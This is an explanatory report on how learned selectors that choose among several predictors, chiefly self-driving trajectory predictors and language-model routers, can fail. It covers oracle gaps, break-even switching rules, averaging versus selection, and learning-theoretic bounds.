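# How learned selectors fail when they choose among several predictors in safety-critical systems

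## What a learned selector is and when it beats its best member

A learned selector is a trained component that chooses which of several predictors to use for each case. Researchers also call it a gate or a router, and the predictors are its members. Engineers build selectors because predictors with similar average performance often fail on different cases, so choosing well enough between them can produce fewer errors than using any one alone. Choosing badly can produce more errors, because the output depends entirely on the chosen member and is wrong whenever that member is wrong.

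A self-driving car, for example, has to predict where a nearby vehicle will go over the next eight seconds. It can use a simple physics rule, which assumes that the vehicle keeps its current speed and direction, or a neural network that has learned from recorded traffic and takes in the road map and the surrounding vehicles. The rule misses every turn. The network can anticipate turns, but on unfamiliar roads its errors can be larger than the rule's. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a selector that scores the rule's path and the network's path and uses the higher-scoring one as the prediction. The researchers trained the selector to give the higher score to whichever path was closer to what the vehicle actually did in each scene. They did this while the network was still learning, so the selector's training included many poor network predictions as well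 as good ones. The physics rule serves here as a fallback, meaning a simpler or more cautious predictor or action that the system uses when the preferred one seems unreliable.

The network needs a fallback because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a system's training data and the cases it encounters in use. With training and test scenes both from Argoverse, a public collection of driving recordings, the network's error was 0.41 m, measured as the average distance between the true path and the closest of six predicted paths. When the researchers trained the network on Waymo's recordings instead and tested it on Argoverse, the error rose to 6.85 m. On the same test, the physics rule, which learns nothing from data, had an error of 3.27 m, and the selector had an error of 3.05 m. Shift can mislead a selector too, since it is also trained on a particular set of cases.

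### Algorithm selection and gated experts

The general problem predates self-driving research by decades. Rice (1975) posed it for algorithms in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue technical report published in print the following year. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field that grew from Rice's report, defines the task as finding a mapping from problem instances to algorithms that gives the best overall performance, given a set of instances, a set of algorithms and a performance measure. Practical methods took another few decades to arrive, and have since brought large improvements on hard combinatorial problems such as satisfiability, which means deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

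Neural-network research reached a similar design from another direction. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small "expert" networks together with a gating network that sees the same input and gives each expert a proportion, the proportions adding up to one. Earlier systems of this kind had used the proportions to blend the experts' outputs and had measured the error of the blend. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, each expert then learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, and many experts end up involved in every case. Their remedy was to treat the proportions as probabilities of picking a single expert:

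error on a case = sum over experts of (probability of picking the expert × that expert's own squared error)

Under this measure, each expert must produce the whole answer by itself. The gate shifts probability towards any expert whose error is below the weighted average, and the system tends to settle on one expert per case. On a vowel-recognition task with 75 speakers, four simple experts trained with a refined version of this measure needed an average of 1,124 passes through the data, against 2,209 for an ordinary network of similar size. Both classified 90% of the test cases correctly, so the experts learned faster but were no more accurate.

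The two error measures correspond to two ways of using a gate. Hard selection outputs one member's prediction, while weighted mixing outputs a weighted average of the members' predictions. If one member predicts that a vehicle will move 2 m and another predicts 10 m, a hard selector outputs 2 or 10, while an equal mix outputs 6. Jacobs and colleagues used both approaches. Their members competed during training, and they scored the finished system using a weighted average. A bad member's error passes through in full if a hard selector chooses that member, but mixing dilutes it.

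*SceneSelect* (2026) is a hard selector for driving. A classifier assigns each scene to a type, and a fixed table maps each type to the trajectory predictor with the lowest average error on held-out scenes of that type. Only the chosen predictor has to run, which keeps computation low. However, every scene of a given type goes to the same predictor, even when another would have done better.

Selectors also differ in the information they use. The one in *SceneSelect* uses only the scene, while the one Li and colleagues built compares finished proposals. Services that pass questions to one of several language models differ in the same way. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey that field in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, and separate routers that decide from the question before any model has answered from those that first obtain an answer and then inspect its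 quality or the model's confidence. The second group has more information but uses more computing time.

### The oracle gap and the share recovered

Two reference points help measure how good a selector is. The first is the best single model, which is the member with the lowest average error when used on every case. A selector that does no better than this adds complexity without improving accuracy. The second is the oracle, an imaginary selector that always picks the member that turns out best on each case. Nobody can deploy an oracle, because it needs to know the outcome before choosing, but anyone with a test set and all the members' predictions can compute how well it would have done. The algorithm-selection literature calls these the single best solver and the virtual best solver.

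The oracle gap is the difference in average error between the best single model and the oracle. How much of it a real selector closes is the share of the oracle gap recovered:

share recovered = (error of best single model − error of selector) ÷ (error of best single model − error of oracle)

Lu (2025), in *Dynamic Model Selection for Trajectory Prediction via Pairwise Ranking and Meta-Features*, gives driving figures that fit the formula. Lu reports that the best single model missed the vehicle's final position by 2.835 m on average, the oracle by 2.371 m, and the selector by 2.567 m. The selector therefore recovered 0.268 m of the 0.464 m gap between the best single model and the oracle, or 57.8%.

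A share of 100% means that the selector matched the oracle, and a share of 0% means that it only matched the best single model. The share is negative when the selector does worse than the best single model, which the version of the score in *sunny-as2* (2020) allows for. Kerschke and colleagues give a range of 25% to 96% for state-of-the-art selectors on combinatorial problems. Some authors compute the ratio separately for each case and then average, which can give a very different number. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026), which compares route-finding algorithms, reports that the same selector closed 48% of the gap without this averaging and 76% with it. The 76% figure leaves out the many cases where the algorithms tied.

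The gap is larger the more the members complement each other, that is, when different members do best on different cases and the winners on some cases do badly on others. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) reports that on the 2017 running-time tasks the oracle was on average 31.8 times as fast as the single best solver. The entrants fell short of the oracle but still beat the single best solver by a good margin. By contrast, *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) tested four driving planners on 24 scenes from regions new to them, and even the oracle reduced the average sideways error by only 0.9 m compared with the best fixed planner. Most of the error remained whichever planner was picked, so a better selector could not have helped much. It therefore makes sense to measure the gap before building a selector. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports a pilot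 study whose plan, fixed in advance, was to build a router only if an oracle over 14 language models beat the best of them by at least 5 percentage points. The oracle got 274 of 294 items right and the best model 245, a gap of 9.9 points.

Passing such a test does not mean that a selector will succeed. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) reports an oracle gap of 6.3 points in its main experiment, of which the learned selectors recovered essentially nothing. One reason is that the oracle uses information no selector has. Suppose that two members correctly answer opposite halves of the questions of some kind, and nothing visible beforehand shows which member will be right. The oracle is then always right, while any real selector is right half the time. More generally, according to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026), the best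 possible selector for a given signal picks the member with the highest expected accuracy given that signal, and its gain over the best single model lies between zero and the full oracle gap. In the paper's tests of eight small language models on four benchmarks, the gap ranged from 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the strongest router that saw only the question recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of it.

Part of a measured gap may also be due to chance. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five copies of one vision-language model that differed only in their random seed, and collected 16 answers from each copy to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a copy as covering a problem if at least 10% of its answers to that problem were correct. The oracle covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best copy. They then shuffled each problem's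 80 answers among the five copies, which erases any real difference between the copies, and an average gap of 9.6 points remained. This happens because the oracle takes the highest score on each problem, including scores that are high by chance.

Storing only one answer per model makes the estimate even less stable. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the oracle's score for one pool of three models ranged from 97.4% to 98.6% depending on which answer the benchmark kept. The best model alone scored 96.1%, so the apparent gap could nearly double by chance. The bias runs the other way when every model gives one fixed answer to each question. Shihab and colleagues prove that the sample gap is then, on average, no larger than the true one, because picking the best single model on the test data inflates that model's score.

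### Calibration

Many selectors rely on the members' own confidence. This works only as far as the confidence is calibrated. When a model is calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Lu notes that raw uncertainty scores from trajectory predictors are often poorly calibrated, so a confident prediction can be badly wrong. The problem is worse when a selector compares several members, because it chooses an overconfident member too often.

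Shihab and colleagues tested a selector that always takes the most confident of eight models' answers. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, it got 64.0% correct, below the best single model's 65.7%. Calibrating the confidence scores, which means rescaling them to match observed accuracy more closely, raised the selector's score to 67.3%. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, calibration raised its score from 54.5% to 58.5%, still below the best single model's 66.0%.

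### How a selector can lose to all its members

Misrouting means sending a case to a member that does worse on it than another available member. An example shows how often a selector can misroute cases and still beat its best member. Suppose there are 100 cases and two members, A and B. A fails on 10 cases, B fails on a different 10, and both are right on the other 80. The selector's number of errors therefore depends only on the 20 disputed cases, where exactly one member is right.

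A selector makes one error for each of the 20 disputed cases on which it picks the wrong member. The oracle therefore makes none, and the worst possible selector makes 20, twice as many as either member. A selector that makes 7 errors beats both members, and one that makes 10 ties with them, as a coin toss would on average. A selector that picks the wrong member on more than half of the disputed cases is worse than both. Overall accuracy can hide this, since a selector that picks wrongly on 12 of the 20 is still right on 88 cases out of 100.

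Cakiroglu and colleagues prove the general version for predictors that either meet a standard on each case or don't. A selector beats the best single model exactly when its error rate on disputed cases is below the oracle gap divided by the share of cases in dispute. In the example, this limit is 10% divided by 20%, or one half. For their five copies of one model, the limit was 11.3% divided by 23.3%, so a router had to choose correctly on more than 51.8% of the disputed problems. None of the routers they tried on those copies produced a detectable gain.

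A selector must be more accurate to beat its best member when the members are unequally accurate. If A fails on 5 cases and B on a different 15, there are still 20 disputed cases, but the best single model now makes only 5 errors. To beat it, a selector has to be right on more than 75% of the disputed cases. A selector that is right on 70% makes 6 errors, so using A alone would be better, even though the selector does far better than a coin toss. If A and B failed on exactly the same cases, there would be no disputed cases, and no selector could change the number of errors.

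### The break-even rule

Counting wrong choices is enough when they are all equally serious. In driving, one wrong choice may add half a metre to the prediction error and another may add ten, so the calculation has to include the size of gains and losses.

Let A be the default, the member that the system uses unless the selector switches to B. On a fraction p of cases B beats A, by g on average. On the remaining fraction, 1 − p, B does worse by l on average, with ties counting as zero. The selector switches to B on a share t of the cases where B is better, which are correct switches, and on a share f of the cases where it is not. Whenever it stays with A, nothing changes. Averaged over all cases, the correct switches bring in t·p·g and the wrong ones cost f·(1 − p)·l. The selector therefore helps only if

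t·p·g > f·(1 − p)·l

Suppose that B is better on 10% of cases, that the selector switches to B on 60% of those, and that gains and losses from switching both average 5 m. In 1,000 cases, B is better on 100, and the selector switches correctly on 60 of them, saving 300 m in total. Among the other 900, 60 wrong switches would lose the same 300 m. For a net gain, f, the share of those 900 cases where the selector wrongly switches, must therefore stay below 60 ÷ 900, or about 6.7%.

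| Wrong-switch share f | Wrong switches per 1,000 cases | Average change per case | Share of the oracle gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 m better | 60% |
| 2% | 18 | 0.21 m better | 42% |
| 5% | 45 | 0.075 m better | 15% |
| 6.7% | 60 | none | 0% |
| 10% | 90 | 0.15 m worse | −30% |

The oracle gap here is 0.5 m per case, and each additional percentage point of wrong switches cancels nine percentage points of the share recovered. The selector in the last row keeps the default in 90% of the cases where it should, but still does harm overall because cases where switching is a mistake outnumber the others nine to one.

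Equivalently, the fraction of switches that are correct must exceed l ÷ (g + l). With equal gains and losses, this threshold is half. If a wrong switch loses 20 m and a correct one still gains 5 m, the threshold is 80%, and f must stay below about 1.7%. A selector must therefore switch very selectively in systems where a wrong switch can do much more damage than a correct one prevents.

Shihab and colleagues make the same comparison for right and wrong answers, calling the gains "rescue" and the harms "loss". In a pilot on GSM8K, choosing the most confident of four models' answers fixed the best single model's wrong answer on 10% of questions (rescue) and replaced its correct answer with a wrong one on 13% (loss), so accuracy fell by 3 percentage points.

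The formula with g and l assumes that the cases on which the selector switches have typical gains and losses, which may not be true. A selector might switch correctly mainly in easy cases, where B is better by only 2 m, and wrongly in confusing scenes where B is worse by 10 m. The 60 correct switches then save 120 m, and 12 wrong ones are enough to lose it, which lowers the limit on f from 6.7% to 1.3%. A selector that catches the large gains and loses little on its wrong switches can tolerate a higher f than the formula gives. The exact test uses the average gain and loss on the switched cases, which requires running both members on those cases and comparing the results.

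Distribution shift can also move the break-even point even if the selector doesn't change. The selector with f at 5% improves the average by 0.075 m when B is better on 10% of cases. If B is better on only 2% of cases in deployment and everything else stays the same, correct switches improve the average by 0.06 m but wrong ones worsen it by 0.245 m, so the selector makes the average 0.185 m worse.

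A designer can lower f by letting the selector switch only when B's predicted advantage exceeds some threshold, though a higher threshold usually lowers t as well. Another option is abstention, in which the system passes the case to a person or a safe default instead of answering automatically. Sometimes no threshold is good enough. In an experiment in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026), a control policy proposed a short sequence of actions, and a selector could replace it with a modified candidate if the candidate's predicted score was higher by a set margin. The researchers chose the margin by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the selector on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The average candidate was worse than the policy's own proposal, and switching at any finite margin made results worse overall, so cross-validation selected an infinite margin,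 which means the selector never switches.

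## Why a wrong choice can cost more than an average

The break-even rule compares a selector with using one member on every case. Designers can also average the members' predictions instead of choosing one. Averaging helps only under some measures of error, and the average can be unsafe even when every member's answer is safe.

### The error of an average

For squared error, an exact formula links the error of an average to the errors of the members. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, though it holds for any kind of predictor:

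squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the mean squared distance between the members' predictions and their average. The formula holds because the mean of the members' squared errors equals the square of their mean error plus the variance of their errors.

Suppose two members predict how far a vehicle will travel, and one overshoots by 1 m and the other by 9 m. Their squared errors are 1 and 81, with a mean of 41. The average of the two predictions overshoots by 5 m, so its squared error is 25. Each prediction is 4 m from the average, so the spread is 16, and 41 − 16 = 25.

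| Method | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best member | 1 m | 1 |
| Average of the two | 5 m | 25 |
| Selector that tosses a coin | 1 m or 9 m | 41 on average |
| Worse member | 9 m | 81 |

The average beats a random choice but is far worse than the right choice. Suppose each member is the more accurate one in half of the cases, so that both have a mean squared error of 41. A selector that picks the better member with probability q has an expected squared error of 81 − 80q. It beats both members if q exceeds 50%, but beats the average of their predictions only if q exceeds 70%.

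A selector can do worse than an average even if it rarely picks the wrong member, because when it does, it takes on that member's whole error, and squaring makes large errors count for much more. The more good members there are, the more an average dilutes a bad one. If nine of ten members are exactly right and the tenth is 20 m off, the average is 2 m off and has a squared error of 4 m². A selector that picks the bad member in 1% of such cases has the same mean squared error, since 1% of 400 is also 4.

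No selector can have a lower error than the oracle, which always picks the best member, but an average can, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one member's prediction is 3 m short and the other's is 5 m too far, the oracle picks the first and is off by 3 m, while the average is off by only 1 m.

The formula guarantees only that the averaged prediction is at least as good as the members are on average. The best member can still be better, as in the example with errors of 1 m and 9 m. If all the members make identical predictions, the spread is zero and averaging gains nothing. Krogh and Vedelsby also point out that the best weight for a member can be zero if it is too inaccurate or too similar to the others.

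The spread is useful because it can be computed before the true answer is known. Since the squared error of the average cannot be negative, the members' mean squared error must be at least as large as the spread. Two predictions that lie 8 m apart therefore have a mean squared error of at least 16 m², whatever the vehicle does. When members disagree strongly, at least one must be badly wrong, but they may also agree because they are all making the same mistake. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training data for five networks that were learning a simple square-wave function. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and added the one on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned the function significantly better than with inputs chosen at random.

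Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people often wrongly cite this formula as the reason all combinations of models work, when it applies only to squared error and an ordinary average. They prove similar formulas for some other measures, but not for counting wrong answers, where the effect of disagreement depends on what the right answers are. For example, when three models vote on a label and two are right, the vote corrects the third. But if only one is right, the vote overrules it, and picking a model at random would have been better.

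Convexity is the more general condition. A measure of error, or loss, is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the separate losses. Squared error and plain distance are both convex, but under plain distance averaging can do no better than a random pick. If two predictions are off by 1 m and 9 m in the same direction, their average is 5 m off, and so is a coin toss between them, on average. Averaging is sure to beat a random pick only if the loss curves upwards strongly enough. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) explain in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* that for such losses the gain is at least a fixed multiple of the spread.

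### When the average is the wrong answer

Suppose a car can safely pass an obstacle in the middle of a road 2 m to its left or 2 m to its right. One member proposes the left path and another the right path. The mean of the two runs into the obstacle. Choosing one path at random would be better, provided the car did not switch back and forth on the approach. Unequal weights help only when they strongly favor one path. If the car needs 1 m of clearance, a weighted average is safe only when one of the paths has at least 75% of the weight.

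Convexity fails here because the true loss is low on both sides of the obstacle and high in between, which squared error does not reflect. Suppose half of all drivers pass on the left and half on the right, and predictions are scored by squared distance from what the driver did. A prediction down the middle is always 2 m off, for a squared error of 4. A prediction of the left path is exactly right half of the time and 4 m off otherwise, for a mean squared error of 8. The path that hits the obstacle therefore scores twice as well as a safe one. The figures that favoured averaging in the previous example also use squared error, so they do not support averaging in a situation like this.

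In driving, it is common for two options to be safe but their average unsafe. A car joining a main road can pull out before an approaching lorry or after it, but the average of the two timings puts the car in front of the lorry. No predictor proposed the averaged path, so any check a predictor made on its own path, such as whether that path stays on the road, doesn't apply to the average.

Many driving systems therefore generate several candidate paths and choose one. In *AlpaSafe*, Wang, Guo and Shi (2026) built a learned selector for a driving model that proposes eight paths at each decision. They ran every candidate in a simulator, at three moments in each of 525 scenes, and recorded whether the car caused a collision or left the road. The car did so in 6.41% of decisions when it took the model's first proposal, 6.10% when it took one at random, and 4.93% when the selector chose. They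 call the comparison exploratory because they settled on the final selection rule after analysing earlier results on the same scenes. The results favour the selector over the other two methods, but they don't show how any of the three compares with averaging the paths, which the study did not test.

### Choosing a manoeuvre and mixing within it

A planner can combine choosing and averaging. In the obstacle example, it can choose a side and then average only the paths on that side. This is safe because any path between two left-hand paths also passes on the left. Averaging is dangerous only when it mixes left-hand and right-hand paths.

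*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, October 2026) describes a driving planner that generates 512 paths the car could physically follow and groups them into families by how sharply the car turns and how much it speeds up or slows down. A neural network gives each path a penalty, which training has made higher for paths that collide or leave the road. Within each family, but never across families, the planner averages the steering and acceleration commands, giving more weight to paths with low penalties, and works out where the averaged commands would take the car. It then picks the family with the lowest weighted penalty.

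The researchers compared this with simpler ways of using the same costs on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings:

| Method | Mean distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the lowest-cost path of all | 0.77 m | 0.13% |
| Keep the lowest-cost path in each family, then choose | 0.68 m | 0.11% |
| Mix within each family, then choose | 0.71 m | 0.07% |
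| Mix within each family, score the mixed paths again, then choose | 0.73 m | 0.15% |

Mixing within families roughly halved the collision rate of the plain lowest-cost choice. One likely reason is that the lowest of 512 estimated costs is often low partly because of estimation error, and a weighted average depends less on any single estimate. But the last row is a reason for caution, because the collision rate rose to 0.15%, higher than with no mixing, when the network scored the mixed paths directly before the final choice. The two ways of scoring the mixed paths were strongly correlated (0.92), so a modest change in the final choice was enough to cancel the benefit.

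The rates are also very low, and the gap between 0.13% and 0.07% is six collisions in 10,000 plans. The researchers laid each three-second plan over a recording rather than having a car drive it, and counted a collision wherever the car's planned position overlapped another road user.

### Matching the oracle more often without reducing error

Judging a selector by how often it picks the same option as the oracle can mislead, because a slightly worse choice and a much worse one count equally as misses. In *Improving While Deployed* (November 2026), a paper on learning from moments when human drivers take over from an automated car, Ren, Zeng and colleagues trained several scorers to rank candidate paths. They tested the scorers on 15,202 moments of ordinary human driving, with 133 candidates each time. The oracle picks the candidate closest, on average over six seconds, to the path the human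 drove.

| Scorer | Picks the oracle's candidate | Mean error over 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.86% | 5.001 m |
| Fixed rules | 0.32% | 3.758 m |
| Trained only on pairs of better and worse paths | 12.65% | 1.734 m |
| The researchers' full method | 12.12% | 1.564 m |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.327 m |

The scorer trained on pairs matched the oracle slightly more often than the full method, yet its error was 11% larger. The contrast is sharper for the fixed rules in the first two rows, which found the best candidate less than half as often as chance but had a much smaller error. Most of the 133 candidates were small variations on 32 original paths, so a scorer could miss the best one with little increase in error. The scorers differed in how bad their choices were when they missed the best candidate, which the break-even rule also takes into account.

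Average error can hide safety problems. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their selector that used all the scene information the driving model had computed, instead of a short summary of it. This version picked a top-scoring candidate in 35.9% of decisions, compared with 34.8% for the version that used the summary, and its choices scored slightly better on average, though both differences could be due to chance. But its rate of at-fault collisions was 0.57 percentage points higher, a statistically supported difference. Designers of safety-critical selectors therefore need to count dangerous outcomes directly.

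In all these driving experiments, the selector chooses among candidate paths within one planning system. The candidates come from the same sensors and the same internal picture of the scene, so if that picture leaves out a pedestrian, every candidate is affected. Separate predictors may represent the scene quite differently, so the findings about the planner and the scorers apply to choosing among them only by analogy.

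### How much data it takes to find the best member

Averaging also has a theoretical advantage when learning from limited data. Suppose a designer has M finished models and n examples, and wants a predictor whose expected error is close to that of the best model. One approach is to pick a single model and use it for all future cases. Statisticians call any method that does this a selector, whereas the selectors in this report choose anew for each case. The alternative is aggregation, which uses a weighted mixture of the models.

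Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, compared the two under squared error. They measured how much worse the result is than the best model, in the worst case over possible data sources. Up to constant factors, this excess error is

picking one model: √(log M ÷ n)

mixing the models: log M ÷ n

With 5 models and 10,000 examples, the first expression is about 0.013 and the second about 0.00016. A hundred times more data reduces the first tenfold and the second a hundredfold. The lower limit on the first holds for every method of picking one model. The mixture gives each model a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total error so far, and averages these weights over the course of the data.

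The extra error from picking one model shrinks more slowly as data grows than the extra error from mixing, because in the worst case some models are almost equally good. With n examples, the measured difference between two models' errors typically fluctuates by about 1 ÷ √n. If the true difference is of that size, the worse model often has the lower measured error, and picking it adds about 1 ÷ √n to the error. A mixture can avoid most of this extra error. If the models' predictions are far apart, averaging them reduces the error. If the predictions are close together, the difference between the models' errors varies little from example to example, so measuring it takes less data.

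The result depends partly on how error is measured. In *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*, Lecué found the same gap for classifiers under losses that curve upwards strongly enough, including squared and logistic loss. When the loss only counts wrong answers, picking the classifier with the fewest errors on the data achieves the slow rate, and no method can beat that rate in the worst case, so mixing has no advantage in rate.

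The other condition is that the slow rate describes a worst case which changes with n. As the data grow, the models in that worst case become ever harder to tell apart. On any fixed problem, the difference between the best model and the rest stays the same, and enough data will reveal it. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that, for predictions between 0 and 1, the probability of picking a model that is not among the best is at most

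M × exp(−n × gap² ÷ 8)

where the gap is the difference in mean squared error between the best model and the closest one that is worse. With 5 models, 10,000 examples and a gap of 0.1, this probability is below 0.002%. With a gap of 0.01, the formula gives a number above 1 and so guarantees nothing. They also prove that a mixing method called Q-aggregation has both strengths, the fast rate in the worst case and the exponential improvement on each fixed problem.

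These theorems apply most directly to selectors that make a few fixed assignments. The driving selector described earlier picks one predictor for each type of scene, so n is the number of examples of that type. Rare types have the fewest examples, so their picks are the least reliable. The theorems are only a rough guide for a neural network that makes a new choice on every case, because it could learn any of far more than M possible rules.

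### Selection against an adversary

The learning rates depend on the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. Another branch of theory drops this assumption and lets an adversary decide which members fail. In each round, the selector picks a member and then learns which members were right.

A deterministic selector, which always makes the same choice given the same history, can lose every round. An adversary works out which member the selector will pick, then makes that member wrong and all the others right. With 2 members and 1,000 rounds, the selector makes 1,000 errors, but the better member makes at most 500 because only one member is wrong in each round. For example, a selector that always picks the member with the fewest errors so far switches back and forth between the two and is wrong every time. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the general result, in which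 the best of K members makes at most 1/K as many errors as the selector. The adversary doesn't need to observe the selector's choices, because anyone who knows its rule can compute them in advance. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result.

The worst case is milder when the members only answer yes or no. According to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a deterministic method can then keep its errors to little more than twice those of the best member, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of members. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer than twice as many. The problem remains even if the method can abstain. When an abstention counts as a fraction c of an error, any deterministic method loses at least c × T ÷ 2 more than the best member over T rounds in an example from *Fast Rates for Online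 Prediction with Abstention* (2020). With c = 0.2 and 1,000 rounds, that equals 100 extra errors.

Randomizing the choice solves the problem. The Hedge algorithm, which *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) traces to work by Vovk, Littlestone and Warmuth, and Freund and Schapire in the 1990s, starts by giving all members equal weight. In each round it draws a member at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and then takes a fixed percentage of the weight from every member that was wrong. The adversary may know the algorithm and the probabilities but, as *Online Learning* (2019) explains, has to decide which members fail before the draw.

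*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that with K members and T rounds, Hedge's expected number of errors exceeds the best member's by at most √(2T ln K), or about 37 for 2 members and 1,000 rounds. If each error cuts a member's weight by roughly 7%, a tighter analysis halves this bound to √(T ln K ÷ 2), or about 19. When exactly one of the two members is wrong in each round, the better one makes at most 500 errors, and Hedge makes at most about 519 on average, compared with the deterministic selector's 1,000.

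A coin toss would also make 500 errors on average in that game, so the worst case shows the value of randomness more than that of learning. Hedge's weights help when one member is better than the other. If one member makes 100 errors and the other 900, a coin toss still makes 500 on average, while Hedge makes at most about 119.

An algorithm can also randomise when averaging the predictions would be unsafe. For example, it cannot safely average a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right, but it can adjust the probability of choosing each, and the expected loss changes in proportion. When the loss is convex and the predictions can sensibly be averaged, the algorithm can instead output their average, weighted by the same probabilities, and its loss will be no higher than the expected loss of choosing one at random.

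For a vehicle, the guarantee has serious limits. It compares Hedge with the best single member, so it does not ensure that Hedge closes any of the oracle gap. It requires knowing afterwards how every member would have done, including those the vehicle did not follow. It also bounds only an expected total over many rounds, so any one draw can still pick a member that is wrong, and that one error can cause a crash. The deterministic result is most relevant to deliberate attacks, in which someone has a copy of the selector and can influence which of its members fail, because ordinary traffic is not designed to defeat the selector's next choice.

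## A selector among three trajectory predictors on the nuPlan driving data

The 57.8% share described earlier comes from a study in which Lu built selectors to choose among three separate driving predictors. Most selectors recovered little or none of the oracle gap. The best recovered more than half of it by Lu's calculation, but several of the reported figures contradict each other, so the true share is uncertain.

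Lu used 1,287 short scenes from nuPlan, a driving dataset. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, with none at night or in heavy rain. In each scene, the predictors receive a road map and two seconds of recorded movement, and predict the recording car's path over the next four seconds.

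### Three members of unequal quality

One predictor combines an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements. It keeps its predictions within a vehicle's physical limits, and Lu describes it as a safety fallback. Another, GameFormer, is a larger network that models road users as players reacting to one another. The third is a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained on extra examples of difficult manoeuvres such as starting a left turn.

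The main measure is final displacement error, the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions at the end of the four-second prediction.

| Predictor | Average final displacement error | Share of scenes in which the full selector uses it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with Kalman filter | 8.12 m | 6.0% |
| Transformer | 7.07 m | 25.3% |
| GameFormer | 2.84 m | 68.7% |
| Full selector | 2.57 m | – |
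| Oracle, as estimated by Lu | 2.37 m | – |

GameFormer is so much better than the other two predictors that a selector could reduce the average error only slightly but could increase it greatly. Compared with using GameFormer in every scene, perfect selection would reduce the average error by 0.464 m (the oracle gap). Using the Transformer in every scene would increase it by 4.23 m, and using the LSTM would increase it by 5.28 m.

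The break-even rule limits how often a selector can wrongly switch from GameFormer to the Transformer. The scenes where the Transformer beats GameFormer can improve the average by at most the oracle gap of 0.464 m. Since the Transformer is 4.23 m worse overall, the scenes where it loses must then worsen the average by about 4.70 m. A selector that switched in every scene where the Transformer is better would still lose its entire gain if it also switched in 10% of the other scenes, assuming typical losses there. If it switched in only half of the scenes where the Transformer is better, the limit would be 5%.

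The full selector switches away from GameFormer in 31.3% of scenes, or about 403 of them. Making the same switches in randomly chosen scenes would have raised the average error by about 1.39 m, but the selector's switches lowered it by 0.268 m, or roughly 0.86 m per switch. On these scenes, at least, the selector was far better than chance at picking out cases where another predictor would do well.

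### Features of the scene and of the members

For each scene, the selector receives 36 numbers, or features. Some describe the scene's geometry, such as how many road users are nearby and how fast they are moving. The others, which Lu calls meta-features, describe how the three predictors behave in that scene.

Lu estimates a predictor's uncertainty by running it eight times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time, and calculating how much the eight predicted paths vary. Lu estimates its stability by slightly altering the recorded movements and measuring how far the prediction shifts. Further features measure how often the predicted path breaks physical limits, for example by accelerating at more than 8 m/s².

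These features take a lot of compute, since the dropout runs alone add 24 predictions per scene across the three members. The LSTM's predictions also hardly changed under dropout, so the dropout feature doesn't indicate when the LSTM is reliable.

### Regression, classification and ranking

A designer can train a selector on such features in several ways. A regression selector predicts each member's error in metres and picks the member with the lowest predicted error. A classification selector directly predicts which member will be best. A ranking selector learns from pairs of members which one should score higher, then scores every member and picks the one with the highest score.

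Lu's ranking selector uses the training loss from RankNet, a method for ordering search results. Leaving out a constant that sets the scale of the scores, Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives the loss for one pair as

loss = log(1 + e^−(score of the better member − score of the worse member))

When GameFormer is better than the Transformer in a scene, the loss is 0.31 if GameFormer's score is one point higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if GameFormer's score is one point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, which pushes the better member's score up and the worse member's down. With three members, each scene provides three pairs.

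The training loss depends only on which member was better, not on how much better. A pair with errors of 2.0 m and 2.1 m therefore counts as much as a pair with errors of 2 m and 22 m. This keeps a few very large errors from dominating the training, which is one of Lu's reasons for choosing ranking. But the break-even rule depends on the size of gains and losses, and this training loss does not directly teach the selector to avoid the largest mistakes. The selector also spends part of its training learning to order the LSTM and the Transformer in scenes where GameFormer beats both, although that order doesn't affect the ideal choice.

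Burges describes RankNet as minimising a smooth approximation to the number of wrongly ordered pairs. Its successor LambdaRank multiplies the training signal for each pair by how much swapping the two items would change the final quality measure. SATzilla'11, which selects among algorithms for satisfiability problems, also learns from pairs and, according to *Run2Survive* (2020), similarly weights each training case by the difference in performance between the two algorithms. *HARRIS* (2022) instead combines a ranking loss with a regression loss, because ranking alone discards the size of the differences.

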